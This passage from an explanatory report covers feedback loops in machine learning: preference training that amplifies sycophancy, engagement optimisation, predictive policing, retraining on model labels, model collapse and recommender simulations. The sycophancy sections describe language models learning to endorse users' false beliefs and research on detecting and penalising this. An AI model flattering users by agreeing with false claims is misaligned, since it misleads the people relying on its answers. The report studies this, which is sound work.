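where $Z$ is the average of $e^{\beta r}$ over the base model's responses and makes the probabilities add up to 1. The exponential appears because KL measures changes in the logarithm of a response's probability. At the optimum, that logarithm has risen by $\beta$ times the reward, minus a constant that is the same for every response. The optimised model is thus the base model with each response reweighted by $e^{\beta r}$. Real training algorithms only approximate this.

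In the example, each agreeing response gets a weight of $1.5^\beta$ and each correction a weight of 1, so training multiplies the odds of agreement by $1.5^\beta$. A base model that agrees with false claims 20% of the time has odds of 1 to 4. At $\beta=1$, training raises the odds to 1.5 to 4, so the model agrees about 27% of the time.

| Agreement before training | β = 1 | β = 5 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
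| 50% | 60% | 88% | 98% |
| 20% | 27% | 65% | 94% |
| 1% | 1.5% | 7% | 37% |
| 0.1% | 0.15% | 0.8% | 5% |

In the table, only the model that starts evenly split and trains at $\beta=1$ ends at the raters' 60%. A larger $\beta$ turns a mild preference into a near-certainty. The value of $\beta$ is meaningful only relative to the size of the rewards, since doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling $\beta$.

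### When training increases agreement

Real responses differ in many ways besides agreement, and their rewards vary accordingly. The covariance theorem of Shapira and colleagues covers this general case. Let $g$ be any property of a response, such as 1 if it endorses a false belief and 0 if it does not. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}[g]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}[g]=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}\!\left(g,\,e^{\beta r}\right)}{Z}$$

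Training makes the property more common exactly when the base model's responses with that property tend to have larger weights than those without it. Because this condition concerns only the base model, a developer could in principle predict the direction of the change before training by sampling and scoring the model's responses.

For a yes-or-no property the change simplifies to

$$\frac{p(1-p)\,(m_1-m_0)}{Z}$$

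where $p$ is the base model's rate of agreement, and $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the average weights of agreeing and correcting responses. In the example at $\beta=1$, $m_1$ is 1.5, $m_0$ is 1 and $Z$ is 1.1. The change is 0.16 × 0.5 / 1.1, or 7.3 percentage points, as in the table.

The factor $p(1-p)$ explains why training barely changes a model that is confident of the facts. It is 0.16 for a model that agrees with false claims 20% of the time and 0.0099 for one that does so 1% of the time. Shapira and colleagues conclude that confidence effectively eliminates the amplification. The table supports this for weak pressure, but confidence mostly delays the effect. At a given $\beta$, training multiplies the odds of agreement by the same factor wherever the model starts. A model that starts at 20% agrees more than half the time once $\beta$ exceeds about 3.4. The threshold is about 11 for a model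 that starts at 1% and about 17 for one that starts at 0.1%. Only a model that never endorses the false claim is unaffected, since reweighting cannot produce a response the base model never gives.

When pressure is weak, $e^{\beta r}$ is close to $1+\beta r$, and the change is approximately $\beta\,p(1-p)$ times the difference between the average rewards of agreeing and correcting responses. A little training therefore increases sycophancy if the mean-gap condition holds, meaning that agreeing responses score higher on average.

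Average scores are not enough to predict the effect of stronger training pressure, because the exponential favours the highest scores. Suppose every agreeing response scores 1, nine in ten corrections score 0, and the tenth correction is unusually clear and scores 2. Agreeing responses have the higher average, 1 against 0.2. If the model starts at 20% agreement, it rises to 29% at $\beta=1$, but drops to 23% at $\beta=2$ and 11% at $\beta=3$ as the few excellent corrections gain weight. Conversely, a handful of very appealing agreeing responses can make a heavily trained model more sycophantic even though corrections score higher on average. A check after light training therefore does not show what heavier training will do.

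### Why a majority for agreement may not be enough

The average rewards depend on how raters choose. Only comparisons between an agreeing response and a correcting one can raise one group's scores relative to the other's. Shapira and colleagues call these mixed pairs and summarise them in one number, the mixed-pair bias statistic:

$$B=\text{average over mixed pairs of }\ln\frac{P(\text{agreeing response wins})}{P(\text{correcting response wins})}$$

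If the Bradley–Terry formula describes the raters correctly, $B$ equals the mean reward gap. When every agreeing response wins 60% of the time, both are 0.405.

$B$ can be negative even when agreeing responses win most comparisons, because the logarithm gives great weight to lopsided defeats. Suppose nine in ten agreeing responses are mildly supportive and beat corrections 60% of the time, while the tenth is so grovelling that it wins only 1% of the time. Agreeing responses then win 54% of mixed comparisons, but $B$ is 0.9 × 0.405 − 0.1 × 4.595 = −0.095, so a little training makes the model agree less. Shapira and colleagues prove that such cases exist for any overall win rate below 100%.

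This offers limited reassurance because training does not have to treat all agreeing responses alike. As the pressure increases, it discards the fawning ones and keeps the mild ones. In this example, agreement starts to increase once $\beta$ passes about 0.1, and at $\beta=1$ it has gone from 20% to 25%. The counterexamples also become implausible when a large majority of agreeing responses usually beat corrections. If 95% of agreeing responses each beat corrections nine times in ten, the other 5% would have to win less than once in a billion billion comparisons to make the gap negative.

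A separate complication is that raters may not fit the formula at all. Bradley–Terry assumes that each response has a single score that accounts for all its comparisons. If raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores can reproduce their choices. Shapira and colleagues constructed a case with four responses in which $B$ is 0.32 but the best-fitting reward has a gap of −0.07. They also proved how bad the fit must be for this to happen:

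$$\text{mean gap}\;\ge\;B-\frac{\varepsilon}{\delta(1-\delta)}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the reward model's average error in predicting mixed pairs, and all real and predicted win probabilities lie between $\delta$ and $1-\delta$. If they lie between 20% and 80%, a $B$ of 0.405 guarantees a positive gap as long as the average error is below about 6.5 percentage points.

### Picking the best of N responses

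A parallel theorem covers best-of-$N$ selection, which keeps the highest-scoring of $N$ responses. Let $U$ be the share of the base model's responses that score no higher than a given one. The chance that the given response beats $N-1$ others is then $U^{N-1}$, and the change in any property $g$ is

$$N\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}\!\left(g,\,U^{N-1}\right)$$

The formula has the same structure as the one for training, with $U^{N-1}$ in place of the exponential weight, but it depends only on the order of the rewards, not their size. If every agreeing response outscores every correction, the system selects an agreeing one whenever at least one of the $N$ responses agrees. For a model that agrees 20% of the time, the chance of this is $1-0.8^N$, which is 36% for two responses, 59% for four and 97% for sixteen. These numbers would be the same for a reward gap of 0.01 as for a gap of 10.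 In practice, responses also differ in qualities such as clarity and length, so the scores of the two groups overlap and the size of the gap does matter.

### How often reward models favour agreement

Shapira and colleagues tested how common these reward gaps are on factual questions from an existing set of sycophancy tests. In some prompts the user tentatively suggested an answer, and in others the user challenged the model's first answer and asked whether it was sure. For each prompt, language models wrote 64 answers under instructions to support the user and 64 under instructions to put accuracy first. The researchers scored all 128 answers with public reward models trained on human preferences, the largest of which had about 7 billion parameters.

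Agreeing answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of prompts. The share was similar for all three reward models, and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer. The researchers then separated the prompts where agreeing answers scored higher on average from the rest, and ran best-of-$N$ selection on both groups with a different language model. As $N$ grew, sycophantic answers became more common in the first group and rarer in the second. The same language model was also more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before it.

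The best-of-$N$ result is close to what the theorem guarantees, because the same reward model both measured the tilt and selected the answers. It shows, however, that a tilt measured on answers written on instruction carries over to another model's ordinary answers. The 30–40% figure is less certain. Instructions to support the user change an answer's tone as well as its content, and the researchers did not control for length or warmth, so the reward models may partly have favoured an encouraging style. Also, not every prompt contained a factual mistake. One asked for the model's favourite colour and suggested blue. Commercial reward models are often much larger than these three and may behave differently. Corrections scored higher on most prompts, so the overall effect of training depends on how often each kind of answer scores higher and by how much.

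### People who rate answers to their own questions

Raters might favour agreement with the user because it seems kinder or more supportive, or because they share the user's belief. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the second cause is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the responses. If so, preference data collected that way should produce more sycophantic reward models and language models than data from independent raters.

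Suppose raters who hold the false belief choose agreement 80% of the time, and other raters choose it 40% of the time. If the people who wrote the prompts also rate the responses, the reward gap is ln 4, or 1.39. If the raters are independent and half of them share the belief, they choose agreement 60% of the time and the gap shrinks to 0.405. If only a quarter share it, they choose agreement half the time and the gap disappears. Independent rating would therefore help most with unusual mistakes and least with popular misconceptions. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that quality checks based on agreement between raters do not remove a bias the raters share, so comparing raters would not expose popular misconceptions.

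The conjecture applies directly to data from users, because a thumbs-up normally comes from the person who asked the question. OpenAI listed this signal among the likely causes of GPT-4o's flattery. Shapira and colleagues did not test the conjecture, and the existing evidence from preference data is only indirect. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* reports that raters are more likely to prefer a response that matches the user's views. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, found that such preferences were weak, were often strongest where agreement was appropriate, and varied between groups of raters. However, their comparison did not isolate the effect of raters having asked the question themselves.

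Shapira and colleagues also see their analysis as a reason to replace human raters with explicit rules or AI judges. But AI judges may have the same problem. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes a reward model fitted to the preferences of Gemma, a Google language model that judged responses by the written principles for Anthropic's model Claude. Those principles explicitly discourage sycophancy, yet the reward model still favoured it.

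### A penalty for agreement

A developer can also leave the preferences as they are and correct the reward. Shapira and colleagues require that, on prompts with a false belief, the trained model agree no more often than the base model did. Of all the models that satisfy this, they look for the one closest, as measured by KL, to what ordinary training would have produced. They prove that there is exactly one, and that training reaches it by using the reward

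$$r(x,y)-\lambda\,A(x,y),\qquad \lambda=\max\left\{0,\ \frac1\beta\ln\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

where $A$ is 1 if the response agrees and 0 if it corrects. In the 60–40 example $m_1/m_0$ is $1.5^\beta$, so $\lambda$ is 0.405 at any pressure. The penalty exactly cancels the raters' preference, and agreement stays at 20%. Training can still reward clarity or good examples, because the penalty does not change how agreeing responses compare with one another, or how corrections do.

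The penalty only prevents sycophancy from increasing. The base model's existing sycophancy remains, and the penalty is zero wherever ordinary training would reduce agreement anyway. Calculating a separate $\lambda$ for every prompt would take too much computation, so Shapira and colleagues also derive a single value for all prompts with false beliefs. This value keeps the average rate of agreement steady, though the rate can rise on some prompts and fall on others.

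The weak point is $A$, because somebody has to build a detector that recognises agreement during training, and the developer must also know which prompts contain a false belief. People often imply their opinions, and a response can endorse one by leaving something out. Suppose the detector catches 90% of agreeing responses in the 60–40 example. The model starts with 18% detected agreement, 2% undetected agreement and 80% corrections. At $\beta=10$ the penalty cancels the extra weight of the detected responses, but each undetected one still has a weight of about 58. Total agreement rises to 62%, compared with 94% without any penalty. A harsher penalty hardly helps, because even if training eliminated every detected response, 59% of the remainder would agree. At $\beta=1$ the same detector would have kept agreement below 21%. A detector that works well under light training can therefore fail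 under heavy training, which gives much more weight to the agreeing responses it misses.

Shapira and colleagues cite an earlier experiment as evidence that such penalties work. In *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, Papadatos and Freedman (2024) trained a simple classifier (a linear probe) to recognise sycophancy from a reward model's internal activity. They subtracted the classifier's score from the reward, giving the reward more weight than the penalty. They then told a language model that the user really liked or really disliked each of 300 poems, asked it to comment on them, and measured how closely the comments followed the user's opinion. When they used the original reward to select the best of up to 32 responses, the comments followed the user's opinion more closely as the number of responses increased, but with the penalised reward they followed it less. *From Constitutions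 to Control* also reports that penalising sycophancy made responses less sensitive to users' stated opinions.

In the poem experiment, Papadatos and Freedman only selected among 32 responses, which gives a system much less opportunity to exploit a detector's errors than a long training run does. They warn that probes can be brittle. They also did not test the later theory's distinctive claim, that the smallest sufficient penalty preserves more of the benefits of preference training than a cruder one. Shapira and colleagues leave that test to future work.

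### Engagement as a target

Raters at least stop to compare two responses, whereas clicks and watch time record what people do in the moment, which may differ from what they would choose on reflection. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) studies a platform whose only goal is to make its users happy. The platform cannot observe happiness, so it treats longer use as a sign of it. The paper compares the platform to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips and refills it, though the guest may have hoped the host would move the bowl out of reach.

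In their model, each user has an impulsive side and a considered side, and welfare means whatever the considered side wants. After each item, the considered side remains interested with probability $q$, so its interest lasts for $1/(1-q)$ items on average. Each of these items is worth $v$ on average and costs $W$, the value of what the user could be doing instead. Later items are worth nothing but still cost $W$. The user would like to stop at that point, but each item has a probability $p$ of hooking the impulsive side and carrying the user on to the next. Kleinberg and colleagues call $p$ the content's moreishness. It adds $p/(1-p)$ unwanted items on average, so expected use $T$ and welfare $S$ are

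$$T=\frac{1}{1-q}+\frac{p}{1-p},\qquad S=\frac{v-W}{1-q}-\frac{pW}{1-p}$$

The considered side also decides whether to open the app in the first place, and stays away if $S$ would be negative.

Take $W=1$ and $v=2$, so that each wanted item brings a net gain of 1.

| Content | p | q | Items viewed | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | 0.8 | 5 | 5 |
| More moreish | 0.5 | 0.8 | 6 | 4 |
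| Still more moreish | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| At the user's limit | 0.83 | 0.8 | 10 | 0 |
| Past the limit | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Interesting for longer | 0 | 0.9 | 10 | 10 |

If a platform changes its content and sessions double from five items to ten, the user's welfare may have doubled or disappeared, and the platform cannot tell which from session length alone. If it kept making its content harder to stop consuming, use would climb steadily until the user abruptly quit.

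Moreishness is not always bad, because moreish content can also be more enjoyable. If the value of an item rises with moreishness, so that $v=2+p$, and $q$ stays at 0.8, welfare peaks at a $p$ of about 0.55, where sessions last 6.2 items and welfare is 6.5. Usage peaks at a $p$ of about 0.90, where sessions last 14.5 items and welfare is zero. Pursuing engagement therefore helps the user until $p$ reaches about 0.55 and harms the user after that.

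Kleinberg and colleagues prove that maximising use can fall short of maximising welfare in only two ways. The content that maximises use may be more moreish than what is best for the user. Or it may hold the user's considered interest for longer but be worth less per item, like a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have done. The second can happen even without impulsive behaviour ($p=0$). For example, videos with $v=3$ and $q=0.5$ give two-item sessions and a welfare of 4, while videos with $v=1.5$ and $q=0.8$ give five-item sessions and a welfare of 2.5. A platform that maximises use would choose the second set.

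In the opposite case, where no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly equal value, maximising use is nearly as good as maximising welfare. For example, if $p$ never exceeds 0.05, average values stay within 0.1 of 2, and the user's ideal content gives five-item sessions, the user loses at most about 1.1 from a welfare of around 5.

Session length alone can't show which case applies, so the platform could ask users how long they had wanted to stay and compare the answer with how long they did. It could also check whether satisfaction increases with session length, or whether fewer people open the app as those who do open it stay longer. The platform could also suggest breaks. People who still want to watch carry on if the content is not moreish, but many leave if it is, which reduces use and increases welfare. Surveys produce far less data than clicks, so Kleinberg and colleagues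 suggest using them to decide how far to trust engagement data, not to replace it. Eliminating unwanted use would be the wrong goal, because people who never open the app have no unwanted use, and in the example where value rises with moreishness, the best content for the user still leads to 1.2 unwanted items per session.

These results are theoretical, and the model may overstate people's ability to protect themselves. In the model, users correctly estimate what an average visit is worth and stay away if that value is negative, so their welfare never falls below zero. People who underestimate how long they will stay could keep returning to an app that makes them worse off. The model also assumes that users' tastes are fixed, so it leaves out habits that form through use.

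## Models and simulations of systems that train on their own effects

The theory so far covers a single round of training, on data the model did not help produce. Once a system's decisions influence its next training data, a small error can grow, shrink or settle at a fixed size. Researchers study these loops mainly with mathematics and simulation, because a real loop can take years to unfold and nobody can rerun it with one part changed.

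### How decisions get into the data

Some systems, like the lender described earlier, receive records only from the cases they selected. Each record may be correct, but the collection is skewed. Other systems train on their own outputs, so the labels themselves may be wrong. For example, people may tag photos with a labelling program, and the developer then trains the next version on those tags.

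People can also change in response to a decision. Pagan and colleagues describe a lender that charges risky-looking applicants a higher interest rate. The extra cost makes them more likely to default, and the lender's records correctly show the defaults. The lender can't tell from these records that the higher rate contributed to the defaults. It could find out only by offering some of these applicants the lower rate.

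Feedback loops can also correct a bias. In one of Pagan and colleagues' simulations of a video recommender, the click histories initially understated one group's interest by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. New clicks gradually corrected the histories, and after 50,000 steps the bias was close to zero. In another simulation, however, users who received no recommendation left the platform, and newcomers tended to come from whichever group was already larger. Each group started with about half of the 1,000 users, but after 10,000 steps the group that was less interested in the video had only 89 members.

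### Patrols and recorded crime

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models a police officer who covers two districts. It represents the crime records as balls in an urn, with one colour for each district. Every day the officer draws a ball at random, puts it back and patrols the district of that colour. If the officer finds a crime, the officer adds another ball of the same colour to the urn.

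If both districts have the same crime rate, the officer's patrols settle at a random split rather than an even one, with probabilities that depend on the starting records. With one ball of each colour at the start, every long-run split is equally likely.

If the two districts' crime rates differ at all, the share of patrols in the district with more crime tends toward 100%. Ensign and colleagues give the example of crime rates of 10% and 11%. They want each district's share of patrols to match its share of crime, which would send 52.4% of patrols to the second district.

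A simplified example shows how this happens. A police department has 100 patrols a month and divides them between districts A and B in proportion to the crimes it recorded in each the month before. In district A, 10% of patrols find a crime, compared with 11% in district B. On average, the numbers change as follows:

| Month | Patrols in A | Patrols in B | Crimes recorded in A | Crimes recorded in B |
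|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 5.0 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 47.6 | 52.4 | 4.8 | 5.8 |
| 13 | 24.2 | 75.8 | 2.4 | 8.3 |
| 25 | 9.2 | 90.8 | 0.9 | 10.0 |
| 49 | 1.0 | 99.0 | 0.1 | 10.9 |

The patrol split is correct in month 2, but the department then counts the difference in crime rates again every month. B has more recorded crime both because slightly more crime happens there and because it already gets more patrols, so the ratio of patrols grows by 10% a month.

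The speed of the drift depends on how long the department uses its records. This department ignores records older than a month. In the basic urn, records never expire, so the drift is far slower. Starting from 100 records per district, B would on average receive only about 61% of patrols by the time A had 10,000 records. The theorem describes a limit that a real police force might never approach if it keeps using old records.

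Ensign and colleagues also ran their urn model with estimates of drug use in Oakland, California, and let 1% of the records expire each day. The two districts with the most recorded incidents had an estimated 3.69 and 2.82 drug incidents a day, so the busier one should have received 56.7% of patrols. Within 1,000 simulated days, it received nearly all of them. Crimes that residents report reduce the error, because these records do not depend on where officers were sent. If reported and discovered crimes count equally, the paper's formula gives the busier district 59.9% of patrols. This assumes that residents everywhere report crime at its true rate.

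The repair is to divide each district's discovered crimes by the chance that a patrol went there:

$$\text{chance of a patrol}\times\text{crime rate}\times\frac{1}{\text{chance of a patrol}}=\text{crime rate}$$

In month 25, the department divides each district's recorded crimes by its share of patrols. For A, 0.92 divided by 0.092 is 10, and for B, 9.99 divided by 0.908 is 11, so the next month's patrols return to the correct split. Ensign and colleagues get the same result by discarding records at random. If 90% of patrols go to one district, they discard 90% of the crimes found there and 10% of those found in the other. This changes only the input to the prediction software, so they could apply it to PredPol, a commercial program. In 300 simulated years, PredPol's predictions varied wildly from run to run and missed the correct split, but when records were discarded this way, the predictions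 varied around the correct split, though they were still noisy.

With the correction, each crime found in A in month 25 counts about eleven times, so one lucky patrol can greatly change the estimate. If no patrols go to A, there is nothing to reweight. The correction also assumes that a patrol is equally good at finding crime in both districts. If officers search more people in B, the corrected records will still overstate B's crime. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their solution may fail when discovered crime does not follow true crime.

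Selective observation can harm a group even when nobody is prejudiced and the groups are identical. In *On Statistical Discrimination as a Failure of Social Learning* (2020), firms estimate from past data how applicants' characteristics relate to their skill. With few minority workers in the data, the estimate for that group can be much too low by chance. If firms then stop hiring from the group, they get no new data about it, and the error can last indefinitely. Firms tend to correct an estimate that is too high, because they hire from the group and see how the workers perform.

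### Predictions that make themselves true

Better records would not help if a prediction changes the people it is about. *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?* (Coate and Loury, 1993) describes employers who decide which workers get a more demanding, better-rewarded job. Only workers who have paid for training can do the job well. Employers see an imperfect test result and the worker's group, but not whether the worker trained. Workers train if it improves their chances of getting the job enough to justify the cost.

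Suppose 20% of trained workers clearly pass the test, 60% of untrained workers clearly fail, and everyone else gets an unclear result. Training costs are spread evenly between zero and the full value of the job. Employers gain as much from a trained worker as they lose from an untrained one, so they accept workers with unclear results if more than half of those workers are trained.

| | Employers accept unclear results | Employers reject unclear results |
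|---|---|---|
| Chance of the job with training | 100% | 20% |
| Chance of the job without training | 40% | 0% |
| Share of workers who train | 60% | 20% |
| Trained share of workers with unclear results | 75% | 33% |

Both columns are stable. If employers accept unclear results from one group and reject them from another, 60% of the first group will train and only 20% of the second, even though the groups started out the same. A hiring model trained on unlimited, perfectly accurate records would recommend continuing to treat the groups differently.

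Microsoft Research's *When bias begets bias* extends this theory to machine learning. It reports that if no rule can assess people without error, using a separate rule for each group can keep a group with few qualified members from gaining more. In the example above, a single rule would work better for two groups of equal size. Across both groups, 57% of workers with unclear results are trained, so employers would accept all workers with unclear results, and the second group would start to train at the same rate as the first. This is the opposite of the advice in the earlier medical example, where separate thresholds removed the errors.

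Subsidizing training for the disadvantaged group raises its qualification rate whether or not an error-free rule exists, according to Microsoft Research. A subsidy worth a fifth of the job's value would raise the group's training rate from 20% to 40%. Among the group's workers with unclear results, 57% would then be trained, so employers would start to accept them, and the subsidy could end without the group falling back.

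Coate and Loury mainly studied a rule requiring employers to give the better job to the same share of each group. The rule can end the stereotype, but employers may instead lower the standard for the group they consider less qualified, which can give its members less reason to train. In a laboratory experiment, Kidd, Carlin and Pot (2008) easily reproduced most features of the good outcome, but participants' behaviour differed from the theory's prediction for the bad one.

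### Retraining on a model's own labels

In *Data Feedback Loops*, Taori and Hashimoto study how far a model can drift when its previous version supplies some of its new training labels. In the earlier example of the cooks, a model that always chose the most likely label called every cook a woman. If its labels then made up half the dataset, the share of cooks labeled as women would rise from 67% to 83%. A model that chose labels at random, in the same proportions as the original data, would leave the share at 67%.

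Most models fall somewhere in between. Suppose a model always overstates a category by $\delta$ compared with its training data, and people supply a share $h$ of the new labels. The excess in the data, $D$, stops growing when the new labels contain the same excess as the old ones:

$$D=(1-h)(D+\delta),\qquad\text{so}\qquad D=\frac{(1-h)\,\delta}{h}$$

If a model overstates a category by $\delta$ more than its training data does, and people write a share $h$ of the new labels, the model's total excess ends up at $\delta/h$. Taori and Hashimoto prove that the drift never exceeds this limit, provided that $\delta$ does not grow with the dataset. When $\delta$ is one percentage point, the limit is two points if people write half of the new labels and five points if they write a fifth, but there is no limit if they write none.

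Taori and Hashimoto repeatedly retrained models on growing datasets that included the models' own labels. In one experiment, half the pictures showed dogs. After about 90 rounds in which the model supplied 80% of the new labels, its share of dog predictions had risen by only 0.8 percentage points, and it had become more accurate overall because it had more data. The model always chose the most likely label, yet its outputs roughly matched the proportions in the data. Taori and Hashimoto attribute this match to a conjectured property of classifiers that fit their training examples almost perfectly.

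Other models drifted much further. The table shows results when 80% of the new examples came from the model.

| Measure | Human data | First model | Last model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women, in pictures of activities that skew female | 70% | 90% | 97% |
| Quotation marks per text, random sampling | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Quotation marks per text, most likely text | 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.7 |
| Toxic texts, random sampling | 23% | 14.5% | 14.5% |
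| Toxic texts, most likely text | 23% | 14.5% | 11.5% |

The picture model started 20 points too high, so the limit allowed a drift of 100 points, which made it useless. For activities that skewed male, the model's predictions became more male. The text model, an early language model called GPT-2, drifted less when it drew each word at random from the likely candidates than when it searched for the most probable text. The toxicity of its text fell further below the human level, so a loop can also amplify a difference that people might welcome.

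Training GPT-2 five times as long, so that it nearly memorised its examples, cut the number of quotation marks in the last row of that comparison from 5.7 to 0.8. But its texts became less coherent, and it copied more from its training data. Taori and Hashimoto assumed that the mix of pictures and prompts stayed the same and that users published every output.

If users do choose which responses to publish, a model can drift even if it copies its data perfectly and no developer has set up a reward. Suppose people are 1.5 times as likely to publish a response that agrees with them as one that corrects them, and the next model trains only on published responses. The odds of agreement then grow by half in each generation. A model that starts at 20% agreement reaches 65% after five generations, the same share that a single round of preference training at $\beta=5$ produced in the earlier example.

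### Training on generated text and images

Random sampling preserves proportions on average, but it can still lose rare things. If a phrase occurs in one of every 1,000 human texts, a model that learns this rate exactly will use it in one of every 1,000 texts on average. Suppose that model writes 1,000 texts and the next model trains only on those. There is a 37% chance that none of them contains the phrase, in which case later models cannot learn it. If every generation repeats this process, about 84% of such phrases will have disappeared after ten generations. The few that survive will have become more common, so the average rate stays the same.

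This is one route to model collapse, in which generative models get worse as they train on the outputs of earlier ones. *Context Collapse* (2026) recounts early research which found that rare events vanish from the outputs and the model's behaviour narrows. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) calls collapse inevitable when models train only on synthetic data. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves a version of this for data that follow a bell curve. Each generation inherits the previous one's errors in the spread of the data and adds its own, so the damage grows faster than a simple sum of the errors.

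Human data can restore lost material. If people write 100 of each generation's 1,000 texts, a lost phrase has about a 10% chance of returning in each generation. Researchers disagree about whether this is enough. *The Deterministic Horizon* argues that even 1% of real data changes the outcome qualitatively, while *Context Collapse* describes a proof that as little as 0.1% of synthetic data can stop a model from improving further.

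These results can both be true, because one concerns whether errors keep growing from generation to generation and the other concerns whether adding more data still improves the model. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) uses a strict definition, under which a model has collapsed if it performs much worse than it would with the same amount of natural data. A model that has stopped getting worse could still meet that definition.

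The risk of collapse also depends on whether synthetic data replace the human data or are added to them. Many experiments that found severe collapse discarded the old data in each generation. Keeping all human and synthetic data from earlier rounds can make the error level off, but *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites other researchers who argue that this only delays collapse. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) concludes that developers need more human data than earlier work implied, and that adding a small fixed proportion is not enough. The evidence therefore supports keeping a substantial share of human data, but it does not establish a minimum share that is safe for every model.

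Developers can also filter synthetic data, for example by keeping only answers that a program has verified. This works for tasks with checkable answers. *SynthSentry* (2026) points out that existing remedies assume the developer controls the loop, knows which model produced the data or has correct labels. A developer who collects text from the web may have none of these advantages.

### Recommenders that retrain every month

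Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025), in *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, simulated two years of purchases by 2,191 Amazon customers. On each simulated day, the same customers bought as many items as they had in reality, but the simulation determined which ones. Each item was a product category, such as vitamins. With a set probability, called the adoption rate, a customer picked from a list of 20 recommendations, and otherwise from a mixture of popular items, past purchases and unfamiliar items. The recommender was retrained after every simulated month.

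The researchers measured diversity with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when purchases are spread evenly over items and approaches 1 when they concentrate on a few. They calculated it for each customer and for the whole shop. When customers followed every recommendation instead of none, the average individual coefficient fell by 11% to 35%, depending on the algorithm, meaning that customers spread their purchases more evenly. With most algorithms, however, the shop's total sales became more concentrated.

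A recommender can increase the variety of products each customer buys while reducing the variety a shop sells overall. For example, if ten customers each buy a different product and a recommender then persuades them all to buy the same three instead, each customer buys three kinds of product rather than one, but the shop sells only three kinds rather than ten.

Whether the feedback loop made customers' purchases more alike depended on the algorithm. LightGCN, which spreads information through the network of customers and purchases, ended up recommending only the 20 most popular items. It reduced collective diversity by 28% and more than doubled the average overlap between customers' purchases. NeuMF, a neural network and the most accurate system tested, reduced the overlap by 33% and left collective diversity about the same.

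A few months later, the same team reached a different conclusion about individuals. *The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) tested eight algorithms on Amazon purchases and on listening records from the music site Last.fm. At the end of the two years, individual consumption was still generally more even at higher adoption rates, especially on Last.fm. But when the researchers held the adoption rate fixed and followed users over time, individual diversity fell month after month with every algorithm. They concluded that the apparent gain came largely from comparing different adoption rates at a single moment.

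It is less clear that the recommenders caused this decline. The researchers report it for all adoption rates, and the rates they simulated included zero. If diversity also falls when nobody follows the recommendations, the way the simulated users choose for themselves must be part of the cause. These users draw 40% of the options they consider from their own most frequent past purchases and another 40% from the most popular items, so buying habits and item popularity can reinforce themselves without a recommender.

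The Gini coefficient is also an imperfect measure of variety, because it is calculated only from the items a person has bought. Somebody who buys two products five times each scores 0, which counts as perfectly diverse. Somebody who buys one product eleven times and nine others once each scores 0.45, despite buying five times as many different products. The 2026 paper describes a similar case on Last.fm, where an algorithm called SpectralCF made individual listening more even without leading people to new artists.

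### Why the simulations disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from differences between the datasets. With full adoption, SpectralCF raised the collective Gini coefficient for Amazon from 0.71 to 0.95, and three of the eight algorithms more than doubled the overlap between customers. On Last.fm, the overlap rose by at most 15%. The Last.fm data had 9,254 artists for 366 users, while the Amazon data had 1,448 items for 1,021 users, so it was much easier for listeners' choices to remain different.

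Details of the simulation also matter. SpectralCF made Amazon customers only moderately more alike in the 2025 simulations, but in the 2026 ones it was among the recommenders that increased similarity most. Both studies used the same source of purchase records but selected customers differently. The earlier study retrained its recommenders on the latest four months of data, while the later one first used all earlier data, then the last twelve months plus the original data. Neither study varied these choices one at a time, so the cause of the difference is unknown.

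Both studies assume that recommendations affect what people buy but never how much. Nobody leaves because of poor recommendations, although such departures nearly emptied Pagan and colleagues' platform of one group. All users follow recommendations at the same rate, and prices and brand loyalty play no part. The range of products is also fixed, but creators shift toward formats and topics that earn engagement, as De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026) point out in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, so a recommender can change what is available to recommend.

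Experiments on live platforms avoid these assumptions but usually end before the model has been retrained many times. Barlacchi and colleagues note that one such experiment, in an online shop, also found more individual and less collective diversity. Tests of remedies are even rarer. Stoecker and colleagues screened 347 papers and found only 24 that tested a bias remedy while the model kept updating. More than half of these measured only performance, not fairness.

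### The EU rule on feedback loops

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, covers feedback loops in high-risk AI systems that continue to learn after they are on the market or in use. Providers must eliminate the risk of "possibly biased outputs influencing input for future operations" or reduce it as far as possible, and must address any such loops with appropriate mitigation measures. The article sets no numerical limit and prescribes no method. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes hiring and credit scoring but not ordinary shopping or music recommenders. Under the 2024 text, the duty applies to the listed uses from 2 August 2026 and to AI in products already covered by EU safety law from 2 August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. Whether the duty binds hiring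 and credit systems in December 2026 depends on whether that postponement has become law.

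## Experiments that plant a known bias and train on it

Simulated feedback loops depend on guesses about how people behave. For a single round of training, researchers can avoid many of these guesses by planting a flaw of known size in data they trust, then training real models on the result. Some of the best-known experiments don't fully follow this design, because the researchers measured a skew that was already in the data or wrote the rules for when simulated users approved.

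### Gender in labelled pictures

*Men Also Like Shopping* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2017) reported the image-labelling case mentioned earlier, in which a model exaggerated the share of women among cooks. The model labelled each picture with the activity and who was doing it. Men were the cooks in 33% of the training pictures of cooking, but in only 16% of the model's predictions for new pictures.

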